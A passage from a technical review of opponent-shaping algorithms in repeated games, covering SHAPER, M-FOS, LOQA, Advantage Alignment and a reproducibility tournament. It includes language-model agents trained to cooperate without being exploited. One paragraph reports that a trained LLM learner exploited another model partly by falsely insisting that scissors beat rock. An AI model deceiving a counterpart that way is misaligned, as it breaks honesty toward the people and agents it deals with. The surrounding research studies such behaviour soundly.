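*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the approach to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, and each chose its move by producing a single token such as "C" or "D". A language model has no recurrent memory to carry over between matches, so the paper's method, ShapeLLM, puts the memory in the prompt. The shaper sees the last round's moves and a running count of all outcomes in the lifetime. The opponent sees only the last round. The opponent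 updates after every match of 20 rounds, and the shaper updates after every five matches.

They tested five games. In their prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 4 instead of 5, and the other payoffs are the usual 3, 1 and 0. The table gives average payoffs per round after training:

| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
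| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the first three games, the shaper got nearly the highest payoff in the table. The results were nearly the same whether the opponent started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. An ordinary learner that was given counts of earlier outcomes within a match still ended up in mutual defection, so the extra information does not explain the shaper's success in the dilemma.

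In Stag Hunt, both players gained. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners had settled on hunting hares, which is safe but pays little, whereas the shaper led its opponent to the better outcome every time. The last game is weaker evidence that shaping produces cooperation, because the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which removed its incentive to defect. The result still shows that a shaper with no incentive to defect can get a selfish learner to cooperate.

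A competent learner should earn at least 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, since always defecting guarantees that much, but the opponent earned only 0.10. By the end it was cooperating almost every time with a shaper that almost always defected. A nearly deterministic policy rarely tries other actions, so the opponent probably defected too rarely to learn from it. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested each shaper after training against the same opponent it had trained with. SHAPER was tested against new learners, which is harder, and the payoffs above do not show whether a trained ShapeLLM agent would succeed against them.

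### How these shapers do against each other

An agent trained against naive learners comes to rely on opponents that yield. Khan and colleagues paired their trained shapers in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma without further training. SHAPER earned 16.5 with a copy of itself, compared with 22.4 against a naive learner. Against M-FOS it earned 7.3 and M-FOS earned 5.1, about what two naive learners would get. Two Good Shepherds earned nothing. SHAPER and the Good Shepherd were the exception, earning 28.6 and 20.2 respectively.

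Results in matrix games are worse. When Lee and colleagues paired M-FOS, SHAPER and their version of COALA-PG in the prisoner's dilemma, each earned between 1.1 and 1.5 points per round, little better than mutual defection. In Chicken, swerving guarantees at least 1 point, but M-FOS earned 0.06 against SHAPER, and SHAPER earned 0.26. Both fell far below their security values because each kept driving straight, waiting for the other to learn to swerve. DUOS, which had trained with copies of itself as well as naive learners, earned more against these shapers in the prisoner's dilemma, with 1.73 against M-FOS and 1.93 against SHAPER, though each opponent earned slightly more than it did.

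The choice of training partners therefore matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm. M-FOS learns to extort or to reciprocate depending on its training partners, and COALA-PG and the in-context agents learn to cooperate only if they train with some easily influenced opponents. A developer has to choose these partners before the compute-heavy training begins, and a wrong guess about future opponents is hard to correct because most of these agents cannot change how they learn after deployment.

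These algorithms are a good choice for someone who expects to meet many naive learners, because the computation used in meta-training is spread over many encounters and a trained shaper starts to influence its opponent within the first few matches. A high score against naive learners is a poor predictor of how a shaper will perform in a population that contains other shapers, and it doesn't show how well the shaper would resist an opponent trained specifically to exploit it. Of the methods described here, only DUOS has been tested against such an opponent.

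## Algorithms that shape opponents through estimated returns

The algorithms in this section shape an opponent by estimating the return it can expect from each of its actions, so they need neither a formula for the opponent's next update, as LOLA does, nor the many lifetimes of play that meta-trained shapers require.

An action value, Q(s, b), is a player's expected return from taking action b in situation s and then following its current policy. In a repeated game, this value depends on how the other player will respond to b. An agent can therefore change its opponent's action values by changing its own responses, and it can calculate this effect without simulating how the opponent learns. Most of these algorithms also assume a rule by which the opponent chooses actions based on their values.

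### Best Response Shaping

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans et al., 2024) assumes that the opponent always plays a best response to the agent's current policy. Computing a new best response after every update would be too slow, so the method trains a network, called the detective, to approximate it for any policy. Before each move, the program simulates short continuations of the game in which the detective tries an action and then moves at random against the agent. The detective's choice depends on the average returns from these simulations.

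The detective trains to raise its own return against past versions of the agent, with some noise added to their parameters. The agent trains to raise its return R₁ against the detective, using the gradient

R₁ × Σ [∇₁ log π₁(a_t) + ∇₁ log π₂(b_t)],

where a_t and b_t are the moves of the agent and the detective in round t, and π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities they gave those moves. An ordinary policy gradient has only the first term. The second term exists because the detective's choices depend on the agent's policy. It pushes the agent towards responses that lead the detective to make moves the agent benefits from.

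Trained this way alone, the agent exploits an opponent that always gives in. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, where an exhaustive search replaced the detective, the agent learned to defect first and then play tit-for-tat. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a best responder cooperates with this policy until the last round, and both players earn 17 points. Ordinary tit-for-tat would earn 15 and its opponent 20. However, two copies of the learned policy defect in all six rounds and earn 6 points each. When trained with exact returns, the agent learned extortion.

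They therefore added a self-play update, which they prove is equivalent, in a symmetric game, to training on the sum of both players' rewards. With this update, the agent learned ordinary tit-for-tat. As with DUOS, cooperation between copies is partly due to a training objective that removes the dilemma.

For the Coin Game, Aghajohari and colleagues also tested the trained policies against Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses each move by playing out many continuations against the policy. The scores are points per step:

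| Policy | With a copy | Against always defect | Tree search's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.34 | −0.31 | not reported |
| Best Response Shaping | 0.33 | −0.11 | cooperates throughout |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 | defects, and earns more than by cooperating |

POLA looks safer than Best Response Shaping against a constant defector, but an opponent that searches for weaknesses can profit from POLA. The ranking of forgiving tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats reversed in the same way in the matrix game. Best Response Shaping loses 5.5 points to a defector over a 50-step game, while a defector in its place would have lost about zero. It therefore has a security loss, even though the search found no profitable way to exploit it.

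Games between the two algorithms suggest that POLA's problem is weak retaliation. POLA defected against a cooperating opponent 950 times, and the opponent defected next in 84% of those cases. The opponent defected while POLA cooperated only 72 times, and POLA retaliated in 31% of those cases. POLA's behavior also varied widely across its six runs. Two exploited other agents, while four cooperated but could be exploited.

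The result is based on three training runs and one search method. Producing it also took a lot of computation. Each run took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and the detective needed at least 64 simulated steps (16 continuations of 4 steps) for every step it played.

### Reciprocator

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, add an incentive to reciprocate directly to the agent's reward. They measure a player's influence in a round by comparing two numbers: the other player's action value given the moves actually made, and the average of that value over the moves the first player might have made instead. The Reciprocator keeps a running balance of influence,

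new balance = old balance + partner's influence on it − its influence on the partner,

and in each round it receives an extra reward of

old balance × its influence on the partner.

Suppose a Reciprocator and its partner each cooperate half the time, and only immediate payoffs count. In the first round, the Reciprocator cooperates and its partner defects. The Reciprocator gets 0, but cooperating against the partner's usual mix of moves would have earned it 1.5 on average, so the partner's influence is −1.5. The partner gets 5, but defecting against the Reciprocator's usual mix would have earned it 3 on average, so the Reciprocator's influence is +2. The balance becomes −1.5 − 2 = −3.5.

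If the partner cooperates in the second round, a defection by the Reciprocator has an influence of −1.5 and earns an extra reward of −3.5 × −1.5 = 5.25. Cooperating would have reduced its reward by 5.25. After this retaliation, the balance is −3.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 0, and the incentive to punish disappears. If the partner had defected again, the balance would have stayed at −3.5 and the Reciprocator would have had a reason to keep retaliating.

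The agent can learn from this reward with a standard policy-gradient algorithm, without derivatives of anyone else's policy, but it must see its partner's rewards to estimate the partner's action values. It estimates the averages from many past episodes, partly to guard against manipulation. If the averages closely followed the latest episode, a partner could defect for a while to lower the standard, and slightly less hostile behaviour would then count as a favour.

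Zhou and colleagues report that Reciprocators led naive learners to mutually beneficial behaviour and resisted exploitation by shapers that model how others learn. Both sides kept learning during these matches, so the result concerns the exploitation of agents that are still learning. Zhou and colleagues criticise LOQA because it has been shown to shape only other LOQA agents, in self-play.

### Deriving LOQA

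LOQA grew out of Best Response Shaping and replaces the detective with a formula. Aghajohari and colleagues assume that the opponent chooses among its actions by a softmax over their values:

probability of b = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′),

where the sum runs over all of the opponent's actions b′. Actions with higher values are more likely, but the opponent still sometimes takes the others.

The earlier two-round example shows what an agent can gain from such an opponent. Both players start by cooperating half the time, and the opponent also cooperates half the time in round two. Only the shaper's response in round two varies:

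| Shaper's response in round two | Opponent's value of cooperating | Opponent's value of defecting | Chance that it cooperates in round one | Shaper's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 3.75 | 5.25 | 0.18 | 3.39 |
| Always defects | 2.00 | 3.50 | 0.18 | 4.14 |
| Defects after defection, otherwise random | 3.75 | 3.50 | 0.56 | 5.05 |
| Copies the opponent's last move | 5.50 | 3.50 | 0.88 | 5.26 |

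Always defecting is the best response to the opponent's play in round two, but it lowers both action values equally, so it doesn't change what the opponent does in round one. Copying gives up points in round two but gains more in round one.

To find such responses by gradient ascent, LOQA uses

Σ A₁(t) × [∇₁ log π₁(a_t) + ∇₁ log π̂₂(b_t)],

where π̂₂ is the softmax estimate of the opponent's policy. The advantage A₁(t) is how much better the agent's prospects are after the moves in round t than they were before. The second term again carries the shaping. LOQA estimates the value of the action the opponent took from the rewards the opponent collected afterwards, which depend on how the agent responded. For the actions the opponent did not take, it uses a trained network's estimates and treats them as constants. Both terms come from the same batch of games.

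The softmax prediction depends on the size of the payoffs. Dividing all the payoffs in the example by ten would lower the predicted probability of cooperation in the last row from 88% to 55%, although the game would otherwise be the same. The formula also sums over all actions, so LOQA works only when the opponent chooses from a fixed list of actions.

### LOQA's league and ablations

Aghajohari and colleagues trained ten LOQA agents on the 3 × 3 Coin Game and played them against other policies without further learning. LOQA agents averaged 0.30 points per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, LOQA scored −0.05. POLA scored a similar −0.03 but took four times as long to train, according to the main text.

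POLA scores the same against a defector in LOQA's league as in the league from *Best Response Shaping*, so the two sets of results are roughly comparable. LOQA cooperates slightly less with copies of itself than Best Response Shaping does (0.30 compared with 0.33), but it loses less than half as much to a defector. However, LOQA's league did not include a best responder, the opponent that revealed POLA's weakness.

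During training, a LOQA agent plays against past versions of itself drawn at random from a pool. The program adds a version every ten updates and can store 10,000, so a run of 6,000 updates discards none. The agent can therefore still face early, less cooperative versions at the end of training.

The researchers removed self-play and the pool in separate experiments. Agents trained without self-play did nearly as well overall but cooperated less with each other. The pool reduced the variance of training. Both features made LOQA more cooperative with itself and harder for a defector to exploit, but neither was essential. Best Response Shaping, by contrast, learned to extort when trained without self-play.

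### Deriving Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment simplifies LOQA until the shaping term contains only quantities that ordinary reinforcement learning already estimates. Duque and colleagues derive it in four steps:

1. Assume that the opponent's probability of taking b is proportional to exp(βQ₂(s, b)), where β sets how strongly it favours better-paying actions.
2. Ignore the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The gradient of the opponent's log-probability in round k is then β∇₁Q₂(b_k).
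3. Expand ∇₁Q₂(b_k). The opponent's value in round k depends on the agent's moves in every later round t, and each of those moves contributes A₂(t)∇₁ log π₁(a_t), where A₂ is the opponent's advantage.
4. Multiply by A₁(k), as in LOQA's gradient, and collect everything that multiplies ∇₁ log π₁(a_t).

The result is an ordinary policy gradient in which a modified advantage replaces A₁(t):

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ × [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] × A₂(t).

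The sum runs over all earlier rounds k, and the discount factor γ gives older rounds less weight. The researchers found that a plain sum divided by t + 1 worked better in practice. The bracket measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far. If it has gone well, the added term favours moves that help the opponent, and if it has gone badly, the term favours moves that hurt the opponent.

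In an example with β = 1, no discounting and one earlier round, two players each cooperate half the time and expect 2.25 points per round. Each player's move raises or lowers the other's expected payoff by 1.75. A player expects 0.75 more than its average when it defects and 0.75 less when it cooperates.

| Opponent's last move | Agent's move now | Agent's own advantage | Added term | Modified advantage |
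|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperate | −0.75 | 1.75 × 1.75 = 3.06 | 2.31 |
| Cooperated | Defect | 0.75 | 1.75 × −1.75 = −3.06 | −2.31 |
| Defected | Cooperate | −0.75 | −1.75 × 1.75 = −3.06 | −3.81 |
| Defected | Defect | 0.75 | −1.75 × −1.75 = 3.06 | 3.81 |

Duque and colleagues call these four cases cooperative, empathetic, vengeful and spiteful. Together they push the agent towards tit-for-tat, but its own advantage favours defecting in every case, so the added term has to be large enough to outweigh it. With β below about 0.24, the agent would still learn to defect after cooperation.

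The paper also proves that LOQA's shaping term has the same form apart from one extra factor, and that LOLA's update contains similar products of the two players' advantages if the policy's gradients satisfy a strong condition. Another theorem states that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria, because at an equilibrium every action a player uses has an advantage of zero. This includes bad equilibria, so if two agents have already settled on always defecting, the added term is zero and does not push them towards cooperation.

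Because the method changes only the advantage, it works with standard algorithms such as PPO. Dropping the sum in step 2 also allows continuous actions, for which LOQA would need an intractable integral.

### From the Coin Game to Commons Harvest

In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents with a memory of the whole match learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they performed much like LOQA, cooperating with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperate, and losing little to agents that always defect. Training took about 30 minutes on an A100.

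The negotiation game has continuous actions. Two agents each bid between 0 and 5 for every item, and an agent that bids p for an item worth v to it earns pv / max(5, p + q), where q is the other agent's bid. Suppose there are two items, each worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. If both agents bid 5 for everything, each earns 3.00. If both bid 5 for the item they value more and 1 for the other, each earns 4.33. If one agent then switches to bidding 5 for everything, it earns 4.67 and its partner earns 2.67, so the payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma.

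Ordinary PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but selfish PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with copies of themselves and lost little to an agent that always bid 5. Training was unstable, and Duque and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the best return instead of the last one. The scores therefore reflect the best policy found during training, and the final policy may be worse.

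Commons Harvest is a much larger test. Seven agents collect apples from six bushes, and each agent sees only an image of its surroundings. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and not at all once a bush is empty. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent play with two exploiters. The score is the average return of the five copies, scaled so that random play gets 0 and an agent trained specifically for the evaluation gets 1.

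Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, and the best baselines scored 0.94. Duque and colleagues followed a contest's rules in reporting the best of ten training runs. If scores across runs follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so 1.63 probably overstates what a typical run would achieve.

The training budgets are also hard to compare. Advantage Alignment trained for 34,000 steps, and the agent used to define a score of 1 trained for a billion. But the 34,000 steps took 24 hours, or about 2.5 seconds each, which is far too slow for single steps of play. Each one is presumably an update that uses many steps of play, so the figures are not evidence that Advantage Alignment needed less experience.

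The weight β strongly affected what the agents learned. With β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as possible. With β = 1, each agent guarded a bush, ate from it in moderation and fired at intruders. With β = 2, agents moved between bushes and left some apples on each, which gave the highest return for the group. This last policy did poorly in the evaluation because greedy agents exploited it. The score of 1.63 came from the agents trained with β = 1.

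### Language models that cooperate without being exploited

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen 2.5, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning makes several families of language models play greedily, even when the models were more cooperative before training. Their games were the prisoner's dilemma with neutral action names, a version of the negotiation game, and Trust-and-Split, in which the players talk.

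In each round of Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange one message each and then make their claims at the same time. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points per round. If the player with the losing hand always gives way, they average 50. The cooperators and defectors in this table are language models trained on summed and individual rewards respectively:

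| Policy | With a copy | Against defectors | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Defectors | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Against defectors, an Advantage Alignment agent scores 1.3 points less than a defector would, while a cooperator scores 10 points less. The defectors earn 30.0 against the agent, far less than they could earn through mutual cooperation, so they have no reason to prefer exploiting it. The agent also exploits unconditional cooperators to some extent, earning 44.9 while they earn 37.1.

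The averages combine two kinds of agent. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which implies that the agents from the other six averaged about 46 when each played with a copy of itself.

Piche and colleagues also trained a new selfish learner against each frozen agent. It ended up cooperating because the agents' retaliation made greed unprofitable. The same kind of learner exploited OpenAI's 2025 open model GPT-OSS-120B, run with low reasoning effort. The learner began to gain an advantage after about 50 training steps, sometimes by falsely insisting that scissors beat rock and so it should get the coins.

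This success makes the failure against Advantage Alignment more convincing. However, that test's averages include all eight runs, even the greedy ones, and an agent that claims everything is hard to exploit for reasons unrelated to reciprocity.

The pool of past agents mattered more here than it did for LOQA. In three runs per setting, the average rewards with a copy were:

| Training method | Prisoner's dilemma | Negotiation | Trust-and-Split |
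|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No pool of past agents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No shared random seeds | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| β = 0 | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Two agents that always claim everything average 82.5 in this negotiation game, so without the pool the agents learned no better strategy than claiming everything. The third row shows results without a technique that estimates advantages by comparing games in which the players were dealt the same hands. This technique helps most in Trust-and-Split, where luck has a large effect on rewards.

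A large β caused a different problem from the one in Commons Harvest. Some agents increased the added term by doing badly themselves, which was possible because the term is a product and is also positive when both factors are negative. Piche and colleagues therefore chose the smallest β that reliably prevented greedy play. The settings did not transfer to another model, Olmo 3, whose outputs became malformed in all three runs.

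### Investment under climate risk

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation in which five companies and three investors manage their capital over a century. Companies can spend money to reduce the chance of climate disasters that would cost everyone. In the original simulation, even extreme incentives to care about the climate hardly changed the outcome, which suggested that the simulation did not pose much of a dilemma. The researchers made climate spending 70 times more effective, which created a clear conflict between individual and collective interests.

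In this version, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, including PPO with climate incentives. It also reached the lowest possible climate risk with less spending, because the companies shared the cost and spent mainly when the risk was rising. Training on the sum of all rewards no longer found the best outcome when there were more than two companies and two investors, probably because it was hard to isolate each agent's contribution to the total. Each run used 70 million steps and took about 4 hours.

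Duque and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on reciprocity. While a policy is improving, the network that estimates its returns lags behind, so the agent keeps doing better than estimated. Its past advantages are then positive on average, and the added term rewards it for helping others regardless of what they have done. If this effect is strong enough, the update becomes the same as training on summed rewards. The effect disappears as the estimates catch up, but by then the agents may have avoided the worst equilibria.

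This early cooperation is unconditional, so it could help a group of learners that all use the algorithm but leave them open to exploitation by a selfish learner. The experiments do not test for this exploitation, because everyone in each group uses the same method. The effect should also reverse when returns are falling, because agents would then do worse than the estimates predict and learn to hurt each other.

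### What the methods need from an opponent

Lee and colleagues point out that all four methods need information about the opponent at every update. Best Response Shaping queries policies directly, and the others use the opponent's rewards or estimates based on those rewards. A developer training copies of one agent has this information, but an agent learning against an unfamiliar opponent usually does not. The requirement matters less if training ends before deployment, because a frozen policy does not need the information.

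With that information, LOQA and Advantage Alignment updates take little compute. Piche and colleagues report the same training times with Advantage Alignment as with ordinary reinforcement learning, at about 6, 12 and 48 hours per run for their three games. Training can still require a lot of play, however, as LOQA's Coin Game runs showed.

The softmax assumption is harder to check, and a constant defector is a poor test of it. In the two-round example, suppose the opponent's first move is fixed regardless of its action values. If that move is defection, copying it earns the shaper 3.5 points in total, the same as always defecting, so the wrong assumption does not lower its score. If the move is cooperation, copying it earns 5.5 points and always defecting earns 7. A shaper that overestimates its influence therefore cooperates too much with unconditional cooperators.

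An exploiter that plans over many updates violates the assumption more dangerously, because it does not always favour the action with the higher value. Best Response Shaping tests its agent against a tree-search opponent, and Piche and colleagues use a trained learner. Both opponents are more sophisticated than a constant defector, but they attack a frozen policy. LOQA and Advantage Alignment agents trained mainly against current and past versions of themselves, so the results do not show what these algorithms would learn from an opponent that was trying to steer them.

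## Running a fair tournament

Most of the results so far come from papers that each used their own games, opponents and settings. In a tournament, every method plays every other under the same rules. Organising a fair one takes six steps: fixing the version of each game, reproducing each existing method to a pass mark set in advance, recording what information each entrant receives, playing all the pairs, turning the payoffs into scores, and giving intervals for the scores. Lee and colleagues followed all six in their 2026 tournament to test DUOS. They also published the result of every pairing, so readers can rescore the tournament and check which conclusions still hold.

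### Fixing the version of the game

Versions of the Coin Game differ in ways that change what a score means:

| Paper | Coins on the board | Penalty for losing a coin | Steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| Aghajohari and colleagues | 1 | not stated | 50 |
| Duque and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2 | 1 in the text, 2 in a figure | 32 |
| Lee and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 16 |

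(For Zhou and colleagues' game, 2 is probably right. They write that players who take both colours equally average zero, which is true only with a penalty of 2.)

The number of coins has the largest effect. On a 3 × 3 board with edges that wrap around, a new coin lands on a player's own cell one time in nine, and one or two moves away four times in nine each. In Lee and colleagues' version, a player can also collect a coin by staying put, so reaching the next coin takes an average of (5 × 1 + 4 × 2)/9 = 1.44 steps. A player that takes only its own coins can earn about 0.69 points per step if a coin of its colour is always on the board. If there is only one coin at a time, the two players split those points and earn about 0.35 each, which is the score Aghajohari and colleagues give for unconditional cooperators.

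LOQA scored 0.30 against a copy of itself, which is 86% of the score for full cooperation in its own game but would be only 43% in the two-coin game. A version of DUOS scored 0.075 in self-play, about 11% of the score for full cooperation in the two-coin game.

Whether a score counts as exploitation depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 2, two players who take every coin average zero, so a score of −0.05 against a defector is slightly worse than mutual defection. With a penalty of 3, they each lose about a quarter of a point per coin taken, so −0.05 would be better than mutual defection.

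Smaller details also affect scores. Lee and colleagues divide the total reward by 15 because the last of their 16 steps gives no reward. Dividing by 16 would lower every score by 6%. M-FOS averaged 71 points per lifetime against a naive learner in its original code, where players have four moves. After the same training in the tournament's code, where players can also stay put, it averaged 98.

### Reproducing the baselines

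If the organisers implement a rival method badly, it may lose for reasons that have nothing to do with the method. Lee and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce a published result for each method where a comparable one existed. They wrote down every check and its pass mark before running it, apart from one later diagnostic for COALA-PG. These are the main checks in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Method | Pass mark | Result | Decision |
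|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Within 0.1 of −0.51 against a naive learner | −0.48 and −0.47 | Entered |
| SHAPER | A reward of 3.15 | 2.97 | Entered with a warning |
| Reciprocator | Shapes a naive learner on 5 of 8 seeds | 0 of 8 with the paper's formula, 8 of 8 with the released code | Entered with the released code |
| LOQA | The published policy on 2 of 3 seeds | 1 of 3 with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the code's | Excluded |
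| Advantage Alignment | Cooperation rates close to the published ones | 0 of 6 seeds | Excluded |

Lee and colleagues had to set SHAPER's pass mark indirectly because its paper used lifetimes of 100 matches of 100 rounds, while the tournament used 50 matches of 20 rounds. A model trained in the longer format scored 3.63 in that format but only 2.67 in the shorter one. They set the mark at 3.15, which required training in the shorter format to recover at least half of that loss, but it recovered only about a third.

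Checking a baseline against its published result can also improve the baseline. In matching pennies, M-FOS earned 0.134 with the learning rate printed in its paper and 0.194 with the rate in its authors' script, compared with a published 0.20. Without the check, the tournament would have used the worse learning rate.

The LOQA result is weak evidence about how often the method works. A method that succeeds in 80% of runs would still succeed on at most one of three seeds about 10% of the time, and one that succeeds in only 10% of runs would succeed on at least one about 27% of the time. The result also doesn't contradict the original paper, because Aghajohari and colleagues show the policy of a single agent and write that LOQA can reach it, without giving a success rate. The check does show that someone who follows the paper or the code cannot count on getting that policy from one run.

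The check also doesn't test LOQA's main evidence, which comes from ten seeds in the Coin Game. Aghajohari and colleagues released the code and seed numbers for that experiment. However, the paper gives the discount factor as 0.7 in the main text and 0.96 in the appendix, so anyone repeating the experiment from the paper alone would have to choose between them.

Luck probably doesn't explain the result for Advantage Alignment, because a method that worked in half of its runs would fail six times in a row less than 2% of the time. Duque and colleagues also make a stronger claim than the LOQA paper. They report that their agents consistently learned a policy like tit-for-tat, with results averaged over ten seeds.

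But Lee and colleagues had to reconstruct the experiment. They found no released code for it, and adapting the authors' code for other games did not reproduce the result. They then rebuilt the method on LOQA's code, which had also failed its check. The original paper does not list its payoffs, so they tried LOLA's payoffs on three seeds and, on three more, the same payoffs raised by 1.5 so that they average zero. Any of these choices could have caused the failure. Piche and colleagues later used Advantage Alignment to train language models that cooperated in most runs, so the failed check is better evidence that the original experiment is poorly documented than that the method does not work.

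The formula in the Reciprocator paper and the released code evidently define different algorithms, and the tournament tested the code. Reciprocator's Coin Game check shows why a pass mark needs a control. To pass, a naive learner partnered with a Reciprocator had to take coins of its own colour at least 56% of the time on average, and it reached 62%. As a control, Lee and colleagues also ran two pairs of naive learners, whose share was supposed to stay at or below 52%. One pair reached 53%, so they judged the check uninformative.

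Organisers should also decide in advance how to treat a method that misses its target. SHAPER stayed in after narrowly missing its target, but LOQA was excluded after missing its own. Excluding LOQA and Advantage Alignment left Reciprocator as the only entrant that shapes opponents through estimated returns, so the tournament provides little evidence about that family.

### Recording what each entrant sees

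The entrants in the matrix games received very different information about their opponents:

| Entrant | What it learns about the opponent's play | Opponent's payoffs | Assumed learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Moves in the last match | No | None |
| M-FOS | Policy after each match | No | None |
| M-FOS-H | Moves in the last match | No | None |
| SHAPER, COALA-PG | Every move in the lifetime | No | None |
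| LOLA-OM, POLA-OM | Moves in the last match, used to estimate a policy | Yes | Naive learner |
| Reciprocator | Policy after each match, plus practice matches | Yes | None |
| Naive learner | Policy after each match | No | None |

M-FOS-H is a version of M-FOS that must work from observed moves, and LOLA-OM and POLA-OM are the versions of LOLA and POLA that model their opponent. SHAPER and COALA-PG respond to a whole lifetime of play, so the organisers supplied their opponents with only an approximation of their policies, with a memory of one round.

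The effect of information is clearest when the same method plays with and without it. M-FOS averaged 1.91 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma, and M-FOS-H averaged 1.73. In matching pennies, M-FOS-H did slightly better, averaging 0.04 compared with 0.01 for M-FOS. The two versions also use different networks, so information may not be the only cause of these differences.

DUOS might have scored highly because it trained with a wider range of partners than M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained only against naive learners. The tournament therefore compares training programmes as well as algorithms. Privileged information does not explain the high scores, because DUOS had less information during play than most of its rivals.

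The information available to the algorithms also varies between games. In the Coin Game, no algorithm receives the opponent's policy, but M-FOS and Reciprocator receive the opponent's rewards. An average over games therefore combines results obtained under different conditions, and a single label such as "uses privileged information" would hide those differences.

### From pairings to scores

In the matrix games, each trained copy of a method played each trained copy of every other method for 128 lifetimes. An entrant's score in a game is its average payoff per round, with equal weight on each opponent and self-play left out. To combine games with different payoffs, Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores in each game so that the worst entrant gets 0 and the best gets 1:

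normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

DUOS's Coin Game result shows the calculation. It averaged −0.119 points per step against M-FOS, −0.373 against SHAPER, 0.230 against the naive learner and 0.454 against Reciprocator. Its score is

(−0.119 − 0.373 + 0.230 + 0.454) / 4 = 0.048.

Reciprocator had the lowest score in the game, −0.559, and SHAPER had the highest, 0.334. The normalised score is therefore

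(0.048 + 0.559) / (0.334 + 0.559) = 0.607 / 0.893 = 0.680.

These are the full results, with 95% intervals for the four entrants that played all five games:

| Entrant | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.680 | 0.815 (0.78 to 0.85) |
| SHAPER | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.713 (0.64 to 0.78) |
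| M-FOS | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0.614 (0.57 to 0.66) |
| Naive learner | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 0.637 | 0.302 | 0.391 (0.35 to 0.43) |
| LOLA-OM | 0.659 | 0.350 | 0.690 | 0.868 | – | – |
| POLA-OM | 0.386 | 0.708 | 0.005 | 0.925 | – | – |
| Reciprocator | 0.159 | – | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – |
| M-FOS-H | 0.292 | 0.751 | – | – | – | – |
| COALA-PG | 0.000 | – | – | – | – | – |

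DUOS has the highest mean but won only one game. SHAPER won two.

### How the ranking depends on the scoring

Counting wins instead of points would turn the prisoner's dilemma results almost upside down, because DUOS lost six of its eight pairings:

| Opponent | DUOS earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| M-FOS-H | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| COALA-PG | 1.61 | 1.62 |
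| LOLA-OM | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| POLA-OM | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| Reciprocator | 2.53 | 1.82 |

M-FOS beat all eight of its opponents but came fourth overall. Ranking by wins would put it first and DUOS seventh of nine. Yet one of M-FOS's wins was by 1.05 to 1.04, which is little better than mutual defection for either player.

Exploiting the naive learner accounts for only part of DUOS's lead. Without that entrant, DUOS would still come first with 1.93 points, but its lead over LOLA-OM would fall from 0.22 to 0.10.

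In Chicken, the ranking depends on which other algorithms enter. Lee and colleagues trained SHAPER for this game only after computing the first scores, in which DUOS led with 1.81 points per round. DUOS earned only 0.07 against SHAPER because both usually drove straight and crashed. Its average over six opponents fell to 1.52, although its play against the other five had not changed. The naive learner and Reciprocator swerved against SHAPER, earning 0.98 and 0.82, and both overtook DUOS. A user who knows which opponents to expect should therefore weight the pairings to match, instead of equally as in the tournament.

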